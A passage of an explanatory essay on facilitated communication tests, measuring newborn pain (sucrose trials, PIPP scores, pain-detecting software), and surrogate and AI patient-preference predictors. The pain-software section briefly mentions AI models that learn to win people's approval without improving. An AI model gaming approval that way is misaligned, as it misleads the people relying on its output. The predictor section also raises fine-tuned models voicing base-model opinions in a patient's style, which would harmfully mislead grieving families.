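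Analysis of writing style leaves a similar gap. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* finds traces of both the user and the person supporting them in text typed with physical support, and describes the writing as a joint creation. But the analysis can't show which of them supplied the content of a given sentence. That matters a great deal if the sentence is "I agree to the operation", though it might not matter much in a poem.

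### Is the test unfair?

Supporters object to message-passing tests for several reasons. Vosseller and others say the tests put severe stress on disabled people to satisfy sceptics, and anxiety makes failure more likely. Douglas Biklen, who championed facilitated communication in the 1990s, thought some users had trouble finding a particular word on demand. Jaswal and colleagues add that telling someone something they don't know is a skill. Speaking children practise it for years with adults who prompt and correct them, whereas letterboard users mostly train on material their helpers already know.

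Saloviita and colleagues designed their study to address the earlier objections. The tester was the school's own speech therapist, whom the pupils knew, and most sessions took place in the usual therapy room, without screens. Pupils could stop when they were tired. The researchers accepted misspellings and near-synonyms.

Anxiety also doesn't explain the pattern of errors. It might lead a child to type nothing or the wrong word, but it would not lead a child who had seen a cup to type about a bus stop that only the facilitator had seen. In the Finnish reading task, the facilitator's word turned up in 35 of the 72 trials in which the two had different words.

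Jaswal's point about practice is better, and it suggests a remedy. A teacher could have the speller practice telling the helper secrets as a game, starting with things the helper knows and gradually moving to things the helper doesn't, and test the speller only after months of practice. If no amount of practice enabled a person to tell the helper something new, the board would be of little use even to its supporters, because what people most need to say, such as where it hurts, is usually something the listener doesn't know.

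The strongest testimony for assisted spelling comes from people who no longer need the assistance. Jaswal and other researchers report knowing nonspeaking autistic people who now type independently and credit the assisted methods with teaching them. When a person types alone, it's clear who is writing, but the later skill doesn't prove that the earlier messages were theirs. One of the Finnish boys learned to read and write a little during his first year or so of facilitation. He could write his name with a pen, but when he typed it with a facilitator whose eyes were closed, it came out as "gåujy".

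David Amaral, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Davis, told The Transmitter that message passing is a very reasonable strategy if researchers test enough people to see for whom assisted spelling works. Jaswal and his co-authors wrote in January 2026 that more such tests "are not what we have in mind". It's difficult to see what else could identify those people while they still need a helper.

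### Silencing a speaker or replacing one

Thinking Person's Guide to Autism complains that sceptics treat nonspeaking people as no more capable than horses. The comparison is unfair if it is about the speller. The failures of Clever Hans, the horse, showed that he couldn't do arithmetic, because the test required arithmetic. A failed message-passing test shows who chose the typed words, but not what the speller thinks or could learn to say. One Finnish girl, shown a teddy bear eating honey, typed "ollo illoillo oppi" with a facilitator but "Teddyeats honey" on her own, using all ten fingers.

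Supporters fear that doubters will silence people who have something to say. Vosseller points out that hearing people used to dismiss deaf people as cognitively impaired, and asks society to "presume competence". The newsletter cites research suggesting that about a quarter of nonspeaking autistic people understand more language than they can produce. Helen Tager-Flusberg, a critic of assisted spelling, co-authored that research. If a letterboard is someone's only means of expression, they lose an enormous amount when others mistakenly take it away.

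Critics fear that a helper will replace the speaker. "You are overlaying your own voice on theirs," Schlosser told The Transmitter. In the 1990s the consequences reached the courts. Baker reports that about 8% of children typed that someone had sexually abused them, and did so only with a facilitator. A false accusation could break up a family. If facilitators habitually write for a child, a real disclosure may also never appear.

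Both harms are grave, but the second is harder to discover. Someone whose helper unknowingly writes for them can't use the board to complain, because the complaint would go through the helper, whereas someone who is wrongly ignored can still push a plate away or learn to use a device alone. So there is a strong case for requiring a blind check before anyone acts on an assisted message that concerns medical treatment or a change of home, or that makes an accusation. The check can be informal. Someone else can discuss the matter with the speller while the usual helper is out of the room, and then a second helper who hasn't heard the conversation can hold the board. Whatever the result, the speller should have every chance to learn methods that need no helper.

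The same problem applies to consent. In the Wheeler study, the facilitators explained the research to the 12 participants and asked whether they would take part. All 12 typed that they would, with the facilitators' help. These answers would not have been evidence of consent if the method didn't work, so the researchers were right to also get permission from parents, guardians or a committee.

Some of the Finnish pupils gave a clearer answer without anyone supporting their arms. Four of the 11 sometimes seemed to resist facilitation, by force or by spitting and kicking, and staff told the researchers that several also resisted it during ordinary school days. The schools and families still treated facilitation as a reliable way for these children to communicate.

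## Measuring pain in newborn babies

A newborn baby can respond to pain by crying or pulling its foot away. Into the 1980s, however, surgeons often operated on newborns who had received little or nothing to prevent pain and could not cry or move because they had been given a paralysing drug.

### Surgery without anaesthesia

One of those babies was Jeffrey Lawson. A doctor who specialised in newborns had assured his mother that he would have an anaesthetic. He died a month after the operation, and she learned from his medical records that he had not had one. He had been conscious throughout, paralysed by a curare-type drug. Other parents came forward after *The Washington Post* published her account, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's article *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals* (2001).

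His treatment was common. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from the 1980s on surgery to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally shuts by itself after birth. In 77% of these operations, the newborn received a muscle relaxant either alone or with only nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic.

Accounts of the doctors' reasons differ. AVMA's article describes a belief that babies' nervous systems were too immature for pain, and that babies would not remember it anyway. According to The Conversation's *The mystery of how babies experience pain*, written by researchers in the field, doctors thought newborns might feel pain but didn't know how much, and feared that the drugs might be too dangerous. The fear about the drugs was the better reason, and a trial could test whether it was justified.

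Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green published such a trial in *The Lancet* in 1987, and *Discovering Pain in Newborn Infants* (2019) reprints the abstract. Sixteen preterm babies having the duct operation received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid painkiller, at 10 micrograms per kilogram. None of the babies could grimace or cry, so the researchers looked for stress hormones in their blood.

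Adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol stayed significantly higher for up to 24 hours after surgery in the babies who had no fentanyl. The babies who had fentanyl needed less ventilator support afterwards and had fewer circulatory and metabolic complications.

A body can release stress hormones without any conscious pain, so the hormones alone could not prove that the babies had suffered. Even without that proof, the trial undermined the case for withholding the drug. Doctors had feared that painkillers would harm fragile babies, but the babies who received the drug recovered better.

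### How a pain score is built

Doctors can observe more signs of pain in babies who aren't paralysed. Researchers have developed more than 40 scales for scoring a newborn's reactions. One of the most widely used is the Premature Infant Pain Profile (PIPP), which Stevens and colleagues published in 1996 and revised in 2012, according to *The influence of skin-to-skin contact on Cortical Activity during Painful procedures*, a trial protocol.

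An observer watches the baby for 15 seconds before a procedure and 30 seconds after it, and gives 0 to 3 points for each of seven items. Three are facial movements, which score more the longer they last. Two are changes in heart rate and blood oxygen. The last two are the baby's gestational age and whether it was awake or asleep beforehand. Premature and sleeping babies react less, so they get extra points.

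Here is an invented example of a full-term baby whose heel a nurse pricks while it is asleep:

| Item | Observation | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gestational age | Full term | 0 |
| State beforehand | Quiet sleep | 3 |
| Heart rate | Rises by 12 beats a minute | 1 |
| Blood oxygen | Falls by 1 percentage point | 0 |
| Bulging brow | 15 of 30 seconds | 2 |
| Squeezed eyes | 15 of 30 seconds | 2 |
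| Deepened crease from nose to mouth | 9 of 30 seconds | 1 |
| **Total** | | **9** |

*EEG, behavioural and physiological recordings following a painful procedure in human neonates* classifies scores of 0 to 6 as minimal or no pain, 7 to 12 as slight to moderate pain, and more than 12 as severe pain. This baby's score of 9 is in the middle band. If its face had stayed still and everything else had been the same, it would have scored 4, which is in the lowest band. Facial expression can contribute 9 of the 18 points available to a full-term baby, so a treatment that relaxed only the face could change the baby's band.

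Trained observers usually agree closely on a PIPP score. *Laser Acupuncture at Large Intestine 4 Compared with Oral Glucose Administration* cites a validation study in which agreement between raters was 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and the scores distinguished painful procedures from painless ones. This is good evidence that observers see the same grimace and that babies tend to grimace after painful procedures. It is weaker evidence that the score measures pain in a baby who has just had a treatment that might affect the grimace without relieving the pain.

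Under the original Premature Infant Pain Profile, a very premature baby sleeping peacefully would score 6 before anyone touched it, because the scale added points for age and sleep. The revised version counts those points only if the baby reacts, according to *Cultural Adaptation and Validation of the Premature Infant Pain Profile-Revised (PIPP-R)*.

### Sugar before a heel prick

Nurses take small blood samples from newborns by pricking the heel. Many first put a few drops of sugar water (sucrose solution) in the baby's mouth, because trials have found that it lowers pain scores. In 2010, Rebeccah Slater and colleagues at University College London published a trial in *The Lancet* that also measured the babies' brain responses.

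The brain measure came from an earlier study, *Evoked potentials generated by noxious stimulation in the human infant brain*. Slater, Worley and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and synchronised the recording with the lance. They found a distinct wave at the top of the head about 560 milliseconds afterwards.

Researchers isolate such a wave with principal component analysis, a statistical method that breaks recordings into a few basic shapes. *The relationship between nociceptive brain activity, spinal reflex withdrawal and behaviour* used the shape that was significantly stronger after a lance than after a harmless touch or during rest. A baby's score is the strength of that shape in the baby's recording.

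The sucrose trial randomly assigned 59 newborns to half a millilitre of 24% sucrose solution or the same amount of sterile water, two minutes before a heel prick that they needed anyway. Neither the parents nor the clinicians and researchers knew which baby had received which. The main analysis covered 44 babies:

| | Sucrose (20 babies) | Water (24 babies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean brain response (95% interval) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) |
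| Mean PIPP score (95% interval) | 5.8 (3.7 to 7.8) | 8.5 (7.3 to 9.8) |
| Babies whose expression did not change | 7 | 0 |

On average, sugar moved babies' PIPP scores from the "slight to moderate" band to the "minimal or no pain" band, so a nurse with only those scores would have concluded that it worked. All seven babies whose faces stayed still were in the sugar group, which would have a chance of about 1 in 500 if sugar had no effect on the face. But the brain response was no smaller with sugar, and the leg muscle that pulls the foot away reacted about as strongly and quickly in both groups. Slater's team concluded that doctors should not interpret the lower scores as pain relief.

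### Does sugar hide pain or relieve it?

The simplest explanation is that sugar reduces the signs of pain without reducing the pain itself. A baby with something sweet in its mouth may suck and swallow instead of grimacing, which lowers its score on the pain scale.

An earlier trial supports this. In 2008 Norman and colleagues gave newborns either glucose or water before pricking the heel with a pin that did not break the skin. Glucose lowered the PIPP score but did not change brain activity, according to the summary in *Can Event-Related Potentials Evoked by Heel Lance Assess Pain Processing in Neonates?*.

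A calm face may also be misleading when a baby has had no sugar. *Improving the treatment of infant pain*, a review that Slater co-wrote, says that signals from an injury can reach a baby's cortex without any visible change in behaviour. A later study, *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants*, found that pain-related brain activity did not match behaviour in babies under stress. Writing about the study in The Conversation, the researchers warned that adults may underestimate the pain of stressed babies.

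The first reply is that the sucrose trial was small. According to HealthDay's *Sucrose May Not Be Effective Analgesic in Newborns*, a comment published with the trial put its chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on the brain at only one in three. The intervals in the table support this complaint, because they are compatible with sugar either cutting the average brain response by more than half or roughly doubling it. Slater's review answers that the brain and reflex measures seem to be more sensitive than facial expressions. That makes them less likely to miss an effect large enough to still a baby's face, but a trial of 44 babies remains small.

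Sugar may relieve something the brain measure does not capture. The wave appears about half a second after the lance, while the PIPP covers 30 seconds, so sugar could leave the initial pain unchanged and still shorten the distress that follows. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as having an emotional side as well as a sensory one, and the EEG wave may reflect more of the sensory side. *Multicentre, randomised controlled trial to investigate the effects of parental touch*, which uses the measure, acknowledges that it does not reflect "all aspects of the pain experience".

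Sugar might also compensate the baby with pleasure without making the heel hurt any less. That would be worth having, but in that case a doctor would be wrong to call sugar a painkiller.

I think the trial shows that a lower score doesn't necessarily mean less pain, though sugar may still help. To separate the explanations, researchers would need a larger trial with a third group given a treatment known to block pain signals, such as an effective local anaesthetic. If the anaesthetic shrank the brain response and sugar did not, sugar would clearly be doing something other than blocking pain signals. Researchers could also study the later distress by checking whether babies given sugar at earlier heel pricks are calmer the next time a nurse takes hold of the foot.

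### Why hospitals still give it

Most reviewers still recommend sugar. Lord, Harding and colleagues (2026), in *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling*, an overview of 22 systematic reviews, conclude that it effectively reduces pain. Thirty seconds after a heel prick, it lowered PIPP scores by an average of 1.74 points. Even if the score measures pain accurately, that is slightly less than the two-point difference that *Kangaroo mother care diminishes pain from heel lance in very preterm neonates* treats as clinically important. In full-term babies, the difference was only 0.87 points, and the interval included zero.

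The overview includes a 2026 Cochrane review by Bueno and colleagues, which covers 29 trials, with 2,764 babies, of sucrose for the pain of drawing blood from a vein. Bueno's team would like future trials to compare sugar with other comforts, such as breastfeeding, instead of with nothing. That is reasonable if sugar's benefit is established. But more PIPP scores would only make the estimate of sugar's effect on the PIPP more precise, without showing whether the PIPP still tracks pain once a baby has sugar in its mouth.

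Holding the baby against a parent's bare skin lowered scores by 3.47 points, twice as much as sugar. A different weakness of those trials is that an observer can usually see which babies are being held. Lord and colleagues list only 6 of the 25 trials in the main review as having a low risk of bias from this. The scale may also understate the benefit, since babies held this way tend to fall asleep, which adds points to their scores. Under its protocol, the skin-to-skin trial mentioned earlier will compare holding with sucrose using brain activity, which avoids the extra points for sleep.

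Most of these doubts do not overturn the practical case for sugar. It is cheap, the trials in Bueno's review reported no immediate side effects from small amounts, and the alternative on a busy ward is often no pain relief. The risk is that staff will give sugar and nothing else. NHS Scotland's *Oral sucrose for procedural pain, neonates* tells staff to give sucrose one to two minutes before a procedure, repeat it every two minutes if necessary, and consider additional therapies if the pain relief is inadequate. A nurse will judge whether the relief is adequate largely by the baby's face, which is the sign of pain that sugar changes most. For a longer or more painful procedure, planning the additional therapy in advance would be safer than waiting for a grimace.

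### Software that reads faces, cries and brain waves

Nurses can't watch every baby all the time, and they don't always agree on how much pain a baby is in. *AVPENet* (Naouali and El Othmani, 2026) cites studies in which agreement between observers ranged from 0.43 to 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Naouali, El Othmani and others hope that software can score pain continuously and more consistently.

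The software first has to find the baby's face, which may be behind a feeding tube or under goggles. *InfantFace* (Bin-Obaid, Cobo and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard face detector that scored 0.98 out of 1 on a large set of ordinary photographs but 0.54 on videos of newborns in hospital. The paper's own detector reached 0.96 after training on such videos. The paper also describes an earlier detector, trained on 36 infants, whose accuracy fell from 99% to 62.7% on 14 infants from a separate dataset.

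Once the software has found the face, it needs labelled examples to learn from, but nobody knows the correct labels. For *Evaluation of Pain in Infants of the First 100 Days of Age*, Acikgoz, Yigit and Celik (2026) recorded 1,000 newborns in a Turkish hospital. Three researchers scored short clips on the Neonatal Pain, Agitation and Sedation Scale and agreed very closely, with kappas above 0.9. The team trained a phone app on one researcher's scores, and it was correct for 82% of the 100 babies set aside for testing.

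"Correct" here means that the app matched the researcher. The paper doesn't give how many of those 100 babies the researcher judged to be in pain. If the number was high, an app that always answered "pain" would also have done well. Even a perfect match would only show that the app scored the babies as that researcher did, including any mistakes.

*AVPENet* has the same difficulty. Its model combines cries with facial expressions and was off by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 for newborns. Nurses provided the labels for those babies, and their disagreements were the reason for building the model. Averaging several nurses' scores can cancel out individual errors, but not an error they all share. If sugar calms a baby's face without easing its pain, every nurse will score the pain too low, and so will software trained on their scores. Cat Royale's play score had a similar weakness, as do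 AI models that learn to win people's approval without improving.

Other teams label each recording by what was done to the baby instead of by an observer's pain score. In *Exploring Remote Photoplethysmography for Neonatal Pain Detection from Facial Videos*, Dhamaniya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used videos of 49 newborns during a heel prick and during milder disturbances, such as a puff of air or a move to another crib. Their software estimates the pulse from tiny changes in forehead colour, and it performed best when they added the sound of crying.

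Hamwi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning classification of EEG responses to pain-related vs non-pain-related stimulus*, applied the same idea to the brain waves of preterm babies. In *Multimodal pain assessment improves discrimination between noxious and non‐noxious stimuli in infants*, van der Vaart, Duff and colleagues (2019) had already applied it to brain activity combined with facial expression, reflexes, heart rate and blood oxygen in 109 babies.

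An event label avoids nurses' errors, but it records that somebody pricked the baby, not that the baby was in pain. If an anaesthetic had completely numbed the heel, the label would still be "pain", and software that correctly detected no pain would be marked wrong. Event labels are therefore most reliable for untreated babies, although hospitals most need to know whether a treatment has worked.

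A useful test would run both kinds of software on recordings from a blinded trial of sugar, water and an effective anaesthetic. Software that reported relief after sugar but not after the anaesthetic would be measuring facial expressions rather than pain. Brain-based software would need the same scrutiny. *Is noxious stimulus-evoked electroencephalography response a reliable, valid, and interpretable outcome measure*, a protocol published in July 2025, sets out a review of whether the EEG response is good enough to judge painkillers in newborns. According to the protocol, the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted some behavioural scales for drug trials, but only because nothing better is available.

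### What parents can and cannot know

Parents decide whether a newborn takes part in research. Acikgoz and colleagues, for example, included only babies whose parents had agreed in writing and in person. The babies in the sucrose trial needed the heel prick anyway, so the research did not add a wound, but about half of them got water when they might otherwise have had sugar. Some supporters of sucrose consider such trials unethical, but they are assuming that sugar relieves pain, which the trial was meant to test.

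Parents can weigh their baby's interests more carefully than a stranger would and may notice that a cry is unusual, but they cannot observe the baby's pain directly. In *Parental Assessment of Postsurgical Pain in Infants at Home*, parents in Kosovo assessed their sons' pain after circumcision, some of them using PainChek Infant, an app that checks for six facial movements in three seconds. The app may help parents who are unsure how to read a grimace, but it relies on the same face they can already see.

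Parents also depend on doctors to tell them what will happen, and Jeffrey Lawson's mother trusted an assurance that was false. She could not have discovered this by watching him, even in the operating theatre, because he couldn't move. Only the written record of the drugs revealed it, which is a good reason to show parents that record routinely.

Permission is hardest to justify when the procedure does nothing for the baby. In the study that compared brain activity, reflexes and behaviour, researchers gave ten babies series of ten pricks on the foot, each with a force equal to the weight of about 13 grams. The mean PIPP score was 2.8 at rest, 3.9 after the first prick and 3.7 after the last, and the differences were not significant. Parents might find these scores reassuring, so before they agree, they need to know that research on the same brain responses has shown that a low score doesn't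 guarantee a baby is free of pain.

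## Deciding for adults who have lost capacity

Unlike newborns, most adults who lose the ability to choose, for example through a stroke or dementia, have spent decades showing others what matters to them. Relatives can use that history to guess what the person would have wanted, and researchers have tested how often these guesses are right.

Somebody else should decide only when the patient lacks decision-making capacity. Under English law, a person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to use it, weigh it and communicate a choice. A person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that someone who can't make a very complex medical decision may still be fully able to make everyday ones. For example, a man who can't compare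 two cancer treatments may still have the capacity to refuse a bath.

### Substituted judgement and best interests

A surrogate is a person who decides for a patient, often a spouse or an adult child. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate tries to make the decision the patient would have made. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what would be best for the patient, traditionally by considering things that almost everyone wants, such as comfort and freedom from pain.

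Suppose a retired dancer is unconscious with a badly infected leg, and amputation offers the best chance of survival. If she often said she would rather risk death than lose a leg, substituted judgement supports trying antibiotics alone. A surrogate who considered only survival and pain would probably agree to the amputation.

The usual legal order begins with an advance directive, in which a person with capacity states how doctors should treat them later or who should decide for them. Most people never write one. Without a directive, the surrogate uses substituted judgement, choosing what the patient would have chosen. If the patient never had capacity, or nobody knows enough about their wishes, the surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests.

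The two standards overlap more than this order suggests. What is good for someone depends partly on what they care about, so a careful surrogate would consider the dancer's feelings about her leg under either standard. But her likely choice settles the matter under substituted judgement, while her other interests can outweigh it under best interests.

### How often relatives are right

Substituted judgement is only as good as the surrogate's knowledge of the patient. Because an unconscious patient can't be asked, researchers test this knowledge by asking people who still have capacity what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and separately asking each person's surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, the person imagines that a stroke has left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months the doctor thinks recovery unlikely. The person says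 whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops, and the surrogate predicts their answer.

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were correct about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin chosen by law, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than either.

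Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about cognitive impairment, reports a median agreement of 71%. But accuracy depends heavily on the question, and in one of the studies it ranged from 17% to 97% across scenarios.

Surrogates make mistakes both when they consent and when they refuse. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 patients to imagine having a stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict what the patients would choose. Given a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and a standard randomised trial, 43 patients said they would join the trial. Their surrogates correctly predicted this for only 9 of them, and would have enrolled 18 others who didn't want to take part. When the alternative was an adaptive trial, whose design changes as results come in, surrogates predicted patients' choices no better than chance.

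Surrogates sometimes err because their own preferences influence their decisions. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports, from interviews and tests with older couples, that surrogates wanted to respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 people in which respondents who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for an imaginary 85-year-old. But couples often share values, so a wife who knows nothing else about her husband's wishes may do well to start from her own.

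Talking about treatment in advance did not make surrogates more accurate in the 16 studies. The dementia review includes two exceptions from the 1990s. One study of 50 pairs linked earlier discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy. In the other, surrogates predicted better if they had listened to the patient discuss personal values with a member of the research team. A conversation led by someone outside the family may therefore help where ordinary family talk doesn't.

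Earlier conversations do seem to make surrogates feel more certain. *I Wish I Knew* reports that the only apparent effect of these conversations is that surrogates are less likely to say they don't know. In the couples study, they gave surrogates confidence that they were making the right decision. That confidence may spare surrogates some distress, but a doctor shouldn't treat it as a sign of accuracy.

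### Predicting from people like the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. Surveys had found that most Americans would refuse life-saving treatment if it left them permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate, and that many would accept treatment if it gave them even a 1% chance of avoiding this outcome. The rule therefore predicted that a patient would want treatment if the chance of recovering those abilities was at least 1%, and would refuse it otherwise. When a scenario gave no percentages, the prediction depended on whether the description sounded hopeful or bleak.

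The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both did better than 68%, probably because the scenarios were easier. Surrogates may still know things the rule leaves out, since the two may have been right about different patients. If so, using both should be more accurate than using either alone.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal called the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their age, education, religion, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would relate these characteristics to treatment preferences. When a patient lost capacity, a doctor would enter the patient's characteristics and receive a probability that the patient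 would want the treatment.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first machine-learning version. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model had only demographic facts, another had information likely to be in medical records, and a third also had richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did, and accuracy reached 70.6%.

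That result is modest but useful, because a hospital could have demographic facts even for a patient with no known relatives. A model that predicts what people tell a survey is also better than one that predicts what hospitals do. Developers of an earlier resuscitation predictor wrote on a BMJ blog that they struggled to decide what to train it on. Their options, which can all differ, were the instruction in each patient's file, the patient's own wish, the decision that patient and doctor would probably reach together, and whether doctors would in fact attempt resuscitation. A model trained on files would learn doctors' habits along with patients' wishes.

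### A model trained on one person's writing

A survey can't include everything that makes one patient different from another. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, give the example of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped and whose brain went without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Statistics might suggest most young women like her would want the feeding to stop, but her emails might suggest she would want it to continue.

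They propose building a system they call the P4 by fine-tuning an existing large language model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text by or about the patient. This text could include medical records, answers to questionnaires, recorded conversations with doctors, emails, blog posts and social media activity. Developers could train the model on the medical material more times than on, say, a shopping history, to give the medical material more influence.

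The finished P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to make the decision, and how strongly they held each preference. A patient might care more about having her sister involved than about which treatment she receives.

Related tests have been promising, but none has covered the full idea. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model released in 2023, on 50 computer-generated cancer patients. GPT-4 was given 28 of each patient's choices and predicted 20 more with about 70% accuracy. In the team's later *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), GPT-4 predicted which of two donor kidneys each of 605 computer-generated patients would accept. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% with one earlier choice by the same patient to 80.0% with five.

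These patients were simulated using statistical models of real people's answers, so they were probably more consistent than real people. GPT-4 also saw their answers to questions very similar to the ones it had to predict. Working out from someone's emails whether they would want a feeding tube is much harder. A newer model might do better, but we can't know that from these experiments.

The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reported that an early prototype agreed with its participants 86.7% of the time. The prototype learns a person's priorities by asking about structured scenarios, rather than by searching through old emails, and suggests treatments that fit them. If participants saw the suggestion before they chose, some of the agreement could be persuasion, so the score can't be fairly compared with the relatives' 68% without knowing whether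 they did. In October 2025, *Patient preference predictors revisited* reported that nobody had yet adopted a predictor in clinical practice.

All these accuracy figures, for relatives and software alike, measure agreement with what people say about imagined situations. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept that no test can fully confirm what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. They suggest also recording the preferences of people who are close to losing capacity and comparing these with predictions from older data.

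### Right on average and wrong for one patient

The stroke study shows how a predictor can have an excellent average and still fail every unusual patient. In its simplest scenario, the 200 patients chose between the clot-dissolving drug and no treatment:

| | Patient wanted the drug | Patient refused the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate predicted "yes" | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted "no" | 4 | 1 |

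The surrogates were right about 192 of the 200 patients, or 96%. A program that predicted "yes" for everybody would be right about 195, or 97.5%, but it would be wrong about all five patients who refused the drug. The surrogates recognised only one of those five. Cohen's kappa was just 0.18 for the surrogates and would be zero for the program.

Personal information could help, but perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose that one of the five had once written to a friend that she would never take a drug that might make her brain bleed. Suppose also that people who refuse the drug are 20 times as likely as other patients to write such a letter. Before anyone reads it, the odds that she would refuse are 5 to 195, or 1 to 39. The letter multiplies those odds by 20:

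odds of refusing = (1 ÷ 39) × 20 = 20 to 39, a probability of 20 ÷ 59, or about 34%

A program that has to answer "yes" or "no" and is designed to be right as often as possible will still answer "yes". The letter would change its answer only if refusers were more than 39 times as likely as other patients to write one. A program that gave the probability and displayed the letter would be far more useful, because the doctor would see that the patient's chance of refusing had risen from 2.5% to 34% and could telephone the friend.

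The same arithmetic applies to the Swiss result. If, say, 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65% of the time without any knowledge of individuals, which is close to the 70.6% reported. Researchers should therefore report how many of the people with the less common preference a predictor identifies, along with its overall accuracy.

### Objections to predictors

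The stroke example supports a common complaint about group data. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the objection that a decision about a patient should reflect that patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or income. Shalowitz and colleagues partly anticipated this, pointing out that using a predictor doesn't require assuming that everyone in a group agrees, and that it uses only characteristics linked to a preference in the data. That answers the charge of stereotyping but not the complaint that the prediction draws on nothing the patient said or did, which is why Earp's team proposed the personalised version.

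Personal data can also be biased. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often contain less about the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. A model could mistake a patient's distrust of hospitals for a wish for every possible treatment. Developers can look for such errors by testing accuracy separately for each group, but only if they have asked enough people in each group what they want.

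A second objection is that correctly predicting a patient's choice is different from deciding as the patient would have. Some philosophers hold that a surrogate should use only the reasons and evidence the patient would have used. A devout woman might have prayed and talked to her priest, with no interest in what other 70-year-olds prefer. A program could predict her choice correctly without using any information about what mattered to her.

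This objection seems too strong. It would also rule out relying on a husband who is sure his wife would refuse dialysis but can't say why, since his guess isn't her decision either. Earp and colleagues reply that a family that wants to respect a grandfather's autonomy is better off knowing he would refuse treatment, even if nobody understands his reasons. They also intend the P4 to inform surrogates, not replace them.

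A surrogate has an advantage over any predictor, because the patient may have wanted that person to decide. Some people would rather have their wife decide, even if she makes a mistake that a computer would not. Shalowitz and colleagues sensibly suggest respecting this preference by letting people state on their advance directives whether they want a chosen surrogate or a predictor to guide their treatment.

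In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of predicting what a patient would choose, but they wanted to control how doctors used the predictions. Some feared that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care. The other five said they would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen, so a more accurate prediction would make no difference to them.

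A language model raises a further problem because it can imitate a person's style. The ethicists Starke and Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, warned that a fine-tuned model might revert to opinions common in its original training data, which could be the opposite of the patient's. If the model gave those opinions in the patient's phrasing, a grieving family could easily believe they were hearing from him. Families who relied on assisted spelling ran a similar risk of mistaking someone else's words for their child's. Earp and colleagues answer that developers can adjust how strongly the personal text influences the model, and that testing will show how well this works.

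They also argue that a P4 could give reasons that people can check. It might cite a 1990 email in which the patient described a friend's father after a stroke and said he himself would never want to live like that. The family can look up the email, which makes it much better than a bare percentage. But finding a relevant email doesn't prove that it influenced the prediction. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four language models on two medical cases, varying the patient's stated values. Every response acknowledged those values, but the aggressiveness of the recommended treatment shifted on average by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. A tester could remove the email and see whether the prediction changes.

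Earp and colleagues first said that a P4 need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates to be worth building. Critics replied that building one takes money, medical staff's time and a great deal of private information. In 2026 the team conceded that the required accuracy isn't obvious and that the case for a P4 is strongest if it is much more accurate than surrogates. However, many patients have no surrogate. For them, even a P4 no more accurate than the average relative would give doctors information they otherwise lack, so these patients seem the best group to start with.

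### Margo and her earlier wishes

Even when a family knows what a patient with dementia wanted, they may still not know what to do.

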